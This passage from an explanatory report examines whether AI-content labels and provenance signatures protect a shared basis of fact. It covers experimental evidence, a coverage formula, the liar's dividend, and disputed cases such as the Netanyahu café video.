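Other features of the experiments could make labels look weaker than they are. The fictional official had no reputation or history, whereas residents may know that their mayor does not talk like the man in the video. Outside the experiments, friends and reporters can also repeat the information in a label to people who missed it.

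China's platforms could provide much better evidence, because they have displayed labels on a large scale since September 2025. The official Chinese figures do not measure whether labeled videos lost viewers or whether people believed them less. Gong's experiment only simulated Chinese and international platforms. A platform could measure the effect directly by randomly varying the size or wording of its labels and comparing how long people watch and how often they share. It would also have to survey some viewers to learn what they believed. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* is a registered plan for a five-group trial that would compare different AI labels while holding content quality, account characteristics and release time constant.

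### Replicated and disputed effects

The evidence is strongest for a modest loss of belief in the labeled item and weakest for effects on other content:

| Effect | State of the evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| An AI label lowers belief in labeled content | Replicated for images and headlines; no significant effect on the accuracy ratings of policy messages | 0.14 to 0.27 SD for images; 2 to 4 percentage points for headlines |
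| True content loses credibility too | Replicated for headlines | About the same as for false headlines |
| A specific warning only partly cancels a deepfake's influence | Replicated in five experiments by overlapping teams, with fictional people | About half of the influence remains |
| A label does not weaken policy arguments | Two studies agree | Close to zero; a loss of up to 1.7 points out of 9.7 is possible |
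| Unlabeled content seems more authentic | Disputed | From zero to about 0.06 SD |
| Disclosure reduces engagement | Found on TikTok and in advertising; no measurable effect on stated intentions in Wittenberg's surveys | 7% to 8% fewer likes on TikTok |
| A label makes false content more credible | One experiment, contradicted by larger ones | Uncertain |

Researchers collected most of the data on belief between 2022 and 2025, before the EU and California required marking. Viewers who now expect AI-generated content to carry a label may be more inclined to assume that unlabeled content is authentic, so the implied authenticity effect is the result that most needs retesting.

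## Whether labels protect a shared basis of fact

A mayor's supporters and opponents may disagree about whether he should resign and still agree on whether he took a bribe. They share a basis of fact if they can settle what happened using kinds of evidence both sides accept, such as recordings or bank statements. Labeling laws rest partly on the hope that people can keep using recordings this way if they can tell which ones are AI-generated.

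The belief experiments measured whether a label changed what individuals thought of a fake, which is an easier test than whether labels protect a shared basis of fact. Suppose a label on the fake confession completely persuaded the mayor's supporters but had no effect on his opponents. Average belief in the fake would fall, but the two sides would move further apart.

### What labels can settle

Labels can make disclosure a norm. If most people who post realistic AI videos say that they are AI-generated, an undeclared video breaks the norm, and others can point that out. Labels also help the many viewers who have no stake in whether a video is real and only want to know if it is.

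Labels and watermarks give journalists a quick way to check whether a video is AI-generated. In October 2026, a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a highway barrier spread online. OpenAI's detector found a SynthID watermark in it, which was enough for Lead Stories to call it AI-generated in *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026). Two weeks later, in *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026), Lead Stories cited Meta's label on Instagram and the creator's disclaimers on TikTok and Facebook, along with forensic detectors.

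Fact-checkers have to do more work when AI-generated content carries no mark. In November, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Saluting Scarred Veteran At Veterans Day Parade Is AI-Generated* (2026) relied on five forensic detectors and on glitches such as disappearing drumsticks. Better generators will leave fewer glitches, so a mark should become more valuable to fact-checkers over time. AFP published more than 500 debunks in the first weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, but *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that fakes largely outpaced fact-checkers' capacity.

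However, the makers of the bear and shark videos had left the marks in place or disclosed that they had used AI, and viewers had no political stake in whether the videos were real.

### What labels leave open

People who want to deceive do not label their work, and incomplete labeling may make their unlabeled fakes look more trustworthy. Publicity about fakes can also make people doubt genuine material, as Clark and Lewandowsky's general warnings did. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University, told AFP that the problem is less that people believe disinformation than that they no longer trust real news.

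Most false content does not involve AI. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated material at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, and AFP's share for the Iran war was between a fifth and a quarter. Full Fact warns that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). AI labels cannot help with a genuine old photo that has a false caption.

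An accurate label can cast doubt on a real event, as with the AI-illustrated flood warning. After a deadly strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack. The deaths were real, but AFP found that the picture was very likely AI-generated.

### The chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made

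Let a be the share of all content that AI made, and c the label coverage. If nobody labels genuine content by mistake, the unlabeled items consist of a(1 − c) AI-made ones and 1 − a genuine ones. The chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made is therefore:

a(1 − c) / (a(1 − c) + (1 − a))

| AI share (a) | Label coverage (c) | Chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 7% |
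| 50% | 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |

Labels always help in this calculation, because without them the chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made would equal the AI share of all content. But as that share grows, platforms must label a larger fraction of AI content to keep the chance from rising. To hold it at 10%, they would need to label 89% of AI content when half of all content is AI-made, and almost 99% when nine-tenths is. At a 90% share, close to half of unlabeled items would be AI-made even on a platform with excellent coverage by today's standards.

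*Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit from August 2026, had a result close to the first row. It examined 400 posts found on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with keywords such as "flood" and "war". It classed 43 as deepfakes, and the platforms had labeled 14 of them. If none of the other 357 posts had a label, about 7.5% of the unlabeled posts were deepfakes. The true figure is probably higher, because the audit counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation. The sample also came from keyword searches, so it does not represent a whole platform.

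The formula leaves out intent, which matters most for a shared basis of fact. If platforms label most AI-made videos but miss the deliberate deceptions, an unlabeled video becomes less likely to be AI-made but more likely to be a deception. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 videos are AI-made and that 10 of those are deliberate deceptions. Without labels, 1% of the videos a viewer sees are deceptions. If platforms label 90% of the AI-made videos but miss all 10 deceptions, 550 videos remain unlabeled. Of these, 50 are AI-made (9%, as in the table) and 10 are deceptions (1.8%, almost twice the share without labels).

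The formula also counts items rather than views, and it leaves out false labels, which discredit genuine items. It assumes that viewers have no other clues, though they may know who posted a video. Few viewers could estimate either a or c.

### How much content AI makes

Nobody has a reliable figure for all media. The best estimates concern text on web pages:

| Content | Date | AI share | What the estimate counts |
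|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Text that AI wrote or edited |
| English-language web pages | July 2026 | 10% | Text with significant signs of AI authorship |
| New English-language articles | Early 2026 | 49.9% | Articles that AI mainly wrote |
| US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% | Articles in which a detector found AI use |
| Top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok | June 2025 | About 25% | Posts containing AI-generated content |

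*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the first estimate. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran two forensic detectors on the English pages and one on the rest. They corrected for the detectors' errors using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when almost no text was AI-made. The share of pages with AI text ranged from about 6% on government (.gov) and university (.edu) sites to 29.5% on .com sites. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. If that rate continued, half of all pages would contain AI text by about the end of 2029.

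The second estimate comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center. They used one of the same detectors on the same archive but found 10% for English pages, compared with Visokay and colleagues' 32.8%. Pew's figure is probably lower because Pew counted only substantial AI use and did not correct for AI text that the detector missed.

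A social media feed consists mostly of recent posts, so the share of AI-generated content among new material is a better guide to what people see there than the share across the whole web. Pew found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of sampled pages carry a publication date, according to its methodology. The 49.9% for new articles is an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite, reported by Search Engine Journal.

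*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos a year. The lower figure is the sum of what AI companies disclose, and xAI's Grok Imagine accounts for 3.8 billion of it. Nobody knows how many of these videos people post, or how many ordinary videos appear alongside them.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019) for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A liar can do this without an actual deepfake, as long as the audience knows that deepfakes exist.

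Under the formula, labels might reduce this benefit by lowering the share of unlabeled videos that are AI-made. If that share is 41%, a mayor who calls a genuine recording fake is making a plausible claim. At 9%, the claim is much weaker, but he can still reply that a forger would have removed the label, and the formula can't rule that out.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with 15,287 Americans to test whether the tactic works. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving one of four politicians who were no longer active. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore, and the other blamed political opponents.

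When people had read about the scandal, both versions raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In the first of these, the share of participants who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. When people had watched the scandal on video, there was no significant benefit in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, a claim that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

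These results are fairly reassuring about video, but they are old. The last survey took place in November 2022, before commercial generators could make a convincing video of a mayor. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments. Schiff and colleagues cannot tell whether greater awareness explains the exception, because the later experiment also followed an election.

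They also found that politicians gained more support by claiming misinformation than by apologizing, and at least as much as by simply denying the story. These claims did not generally reduce trust in the media. A single lie may therefore help a politician without damaging the shared basis of fact, though the experiments could not show what happens after years of such claims.

### Genuine recordings that people called fake

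The best-documented recent case began on 12 March 2026, when Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, gave a press conference during the war with Iran. In a blurry still from the video, his hand seemed to have six fingers. Social media users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how Netanyahu then posted a video from a café, in which he held up his hands, and later another filmed outdoors. Users found supposed errors in both, including a coffee cup that stayed full and a ring that seemed to vanish. X's chatbot Grok told users that the footage was fake.

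Three expert teams examined the café video for WITNESS and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. But Chopra reports that a public detector rated it "96.9 percent AI-generated", a result skeptics could cite. LatestLY's *Benjamin Netanyahu Death Rumours* reports that Reuters confirmed the visit from independent footage and photos by the café's staff. PolitiFact found signs of AI generation in another video shared during the same episode, which showed a wounded Netanyahu lying on rubble.

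Neither Chowdhury nor Chopra mentions a signed record for any of the genuine videos. Such a record could have helped people who were unsure, but it would probably have done little to persuade the most committed skeptics, who moved on to a new clue whenever someone explained the last one. The size of each group is unknown, because not everyone who saw a post with five million views believed it.

Other cases have come from politicians. In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press headline cited in *CivicBench* (2026). In October 2026 President Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of riots in France. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not identify the images. Fakes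 may well have circulated, but nobody could check the images for a mark without knowing which ones he meant, and the accusation could also cast doubt on genuine footage.

In Sudan, a public figure dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that most people who responded rejected his claim, although they were more uncertain than people responding to an actual deepfake. Many thought AI could not imitate the recording's inside jokes and local jargon. That was a sensible test at the time, but it will fail as voice generators improve.

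Provenance data settled none of these disputes, as far as the published accounts show. Marks have exposed fakes such as the bear video, but in the Netanyahu case the evidence for authenticity came from witnesses, other cameras and experts.

Courts have more ways than the public does to test a claim that a recording is fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that filmed statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, although the video had been on YouTube for years. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath, according to Techblog, a Greek technology site. International courts may find such claims harder to test, because the people who filmed a war crime may be dead or in hiding. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which examines the International Criminal Court, argues that a claim of fakery can help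 the defense even if the judges reject it. For example, prosecutors may have to spend months authenticating a video.

### Marking what is real instead

If labels cannot catch determined forgers, people could instead authenticate genuine recordings and treat everything else as unknown. Thomas Nowotny, who leads an AI research group at the University of Sussex, told AFP that people should start treating photos, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay", as second-hand claims only as good as their source. WITNESS already helps human rights groups confirm that their footage is real before anyone challenges it. Its director, Sam Gregory, supports C2PA records but also wants better forensic detectors. He considers individual efforts to protect footage necessary but insufficient.

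Honest people have a reason to cooperate with this approach, whereas labeling fakes depends partly on cooperation from people who want to deceive. Critics object to doubting content by default. Hannah Covington of the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit, warns that bad actors want people to think that everything can be faked. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said that verifying everything is exhausting and that not everyone has the means to do it, according to Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026). In 2019, Chesney and Citron discussed an extreme version of the approach, an "alibi service" that would record a person's whole life so that they could disprove any fake. They said such logging would be destructive to privacy.

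Signing could also harm witnesses whose devices cannot sign, or who remove the record for their own safety. Let a be the share of all content that is AI-made, and s the share of genuine content with a trusted signature. If nobody labels AI content, the chance that an unsigned item is AI-made is a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − s)). When half of all content is AI-made and 10% of genuine content is signed, the chance is 53%, so a missing signature is weak evidence that an item is AI-made. When 90% of genuine content is signed, the chance rises to 91%, so wider use of signing would make a genuine video from a cheap phone that cannot sign look more suspicious.

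Labeling AI content and signing genuine content together reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose that half of 1,000 items are AI-made, platforms label 90% of the AI content, and cameras sign 90% of the genuine content. Only 100 items would have neither mark, and half of those would be AI-made. A viewer would know where the other 900 came from but be as unsure as before about those 100, which would probably include items like a forger's fake confession and a clerk's secret recording of a real bribe.

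Viewers would need other evidence for those items. In the Netanyahu case, Reuters found people and cameras that had independently recorded the same visit. This method works without approved devices, but it takes staff and time, and a small town may have no reporter to do it.

### Cheaper fakes, automated accounts and routine editing

Low-cost generation increases the share of content made by AI and also lets one person fabricate corroboration. A forger could post fake videos of the mayor's confession from three camera angles and have AI agents pose as witnesses from the bar on dozens of accounts. The agents' posts could be too short to need a watermark under the EU's code, so the fake testimony might be unmarked even if every company involved had signed the code.

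A label on each item does not show whether a person runs the account. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that in August 2025 the research group AI Forensics examined TikTok accounts run by AI agents and found labels on fewer than half of their posts. TikTok itself had labeled about 1%. Account labels such as Instagram's "AI-generated profile" are better suited to identifying such accounts, but they too depend on the operator's honesty or on detection.

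Routine AI editing creates a different problem, because the formula and most labels allow only two categories, AI-made or not. Platforms disagree about how much AI involvement makes an item AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that TikTok counts any content that AI generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv counts only works produced entirely or mostly by AI.

Both definitions have flaws. If AI generated 10 of 100 pictures outright and phone software used AI to touch up another 54, the broad definition would require labels on all 64. Only 16% of the labeled pictures would be fully synthetic, so viewers might learn to ignore the label. The narrow definition would require labels on only the 10, leaving a real photo of a mayor unlabeled even if AI had been used to add an envelope of cash to his hand.

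A label that describes the change, such as "AI added an object", would be more useful than one that only states whether AI was used. C2PA records and the EU's "AI modified" icon already provide some of this detail. But a list of changes may not show which ones matter. Replacing a gray sky is harmless in a portrait of a mayor but misleading in a photo meant to show when he met a contractor.

Mixed authorship is even harder to label in text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a forensic detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated, according to Visokay and colleagues. The author denied using AI, and the organizers had not announced a conclusion when the study appeared. Visokay and colleagues warn that a detector's classification of a text as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated does not establish who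 wrote it. If a writer drafts a story, has a chatbot polish it and then rewrites half of the sentences, readers would not know which of the three labels to apply even if they had a complete record of the process.
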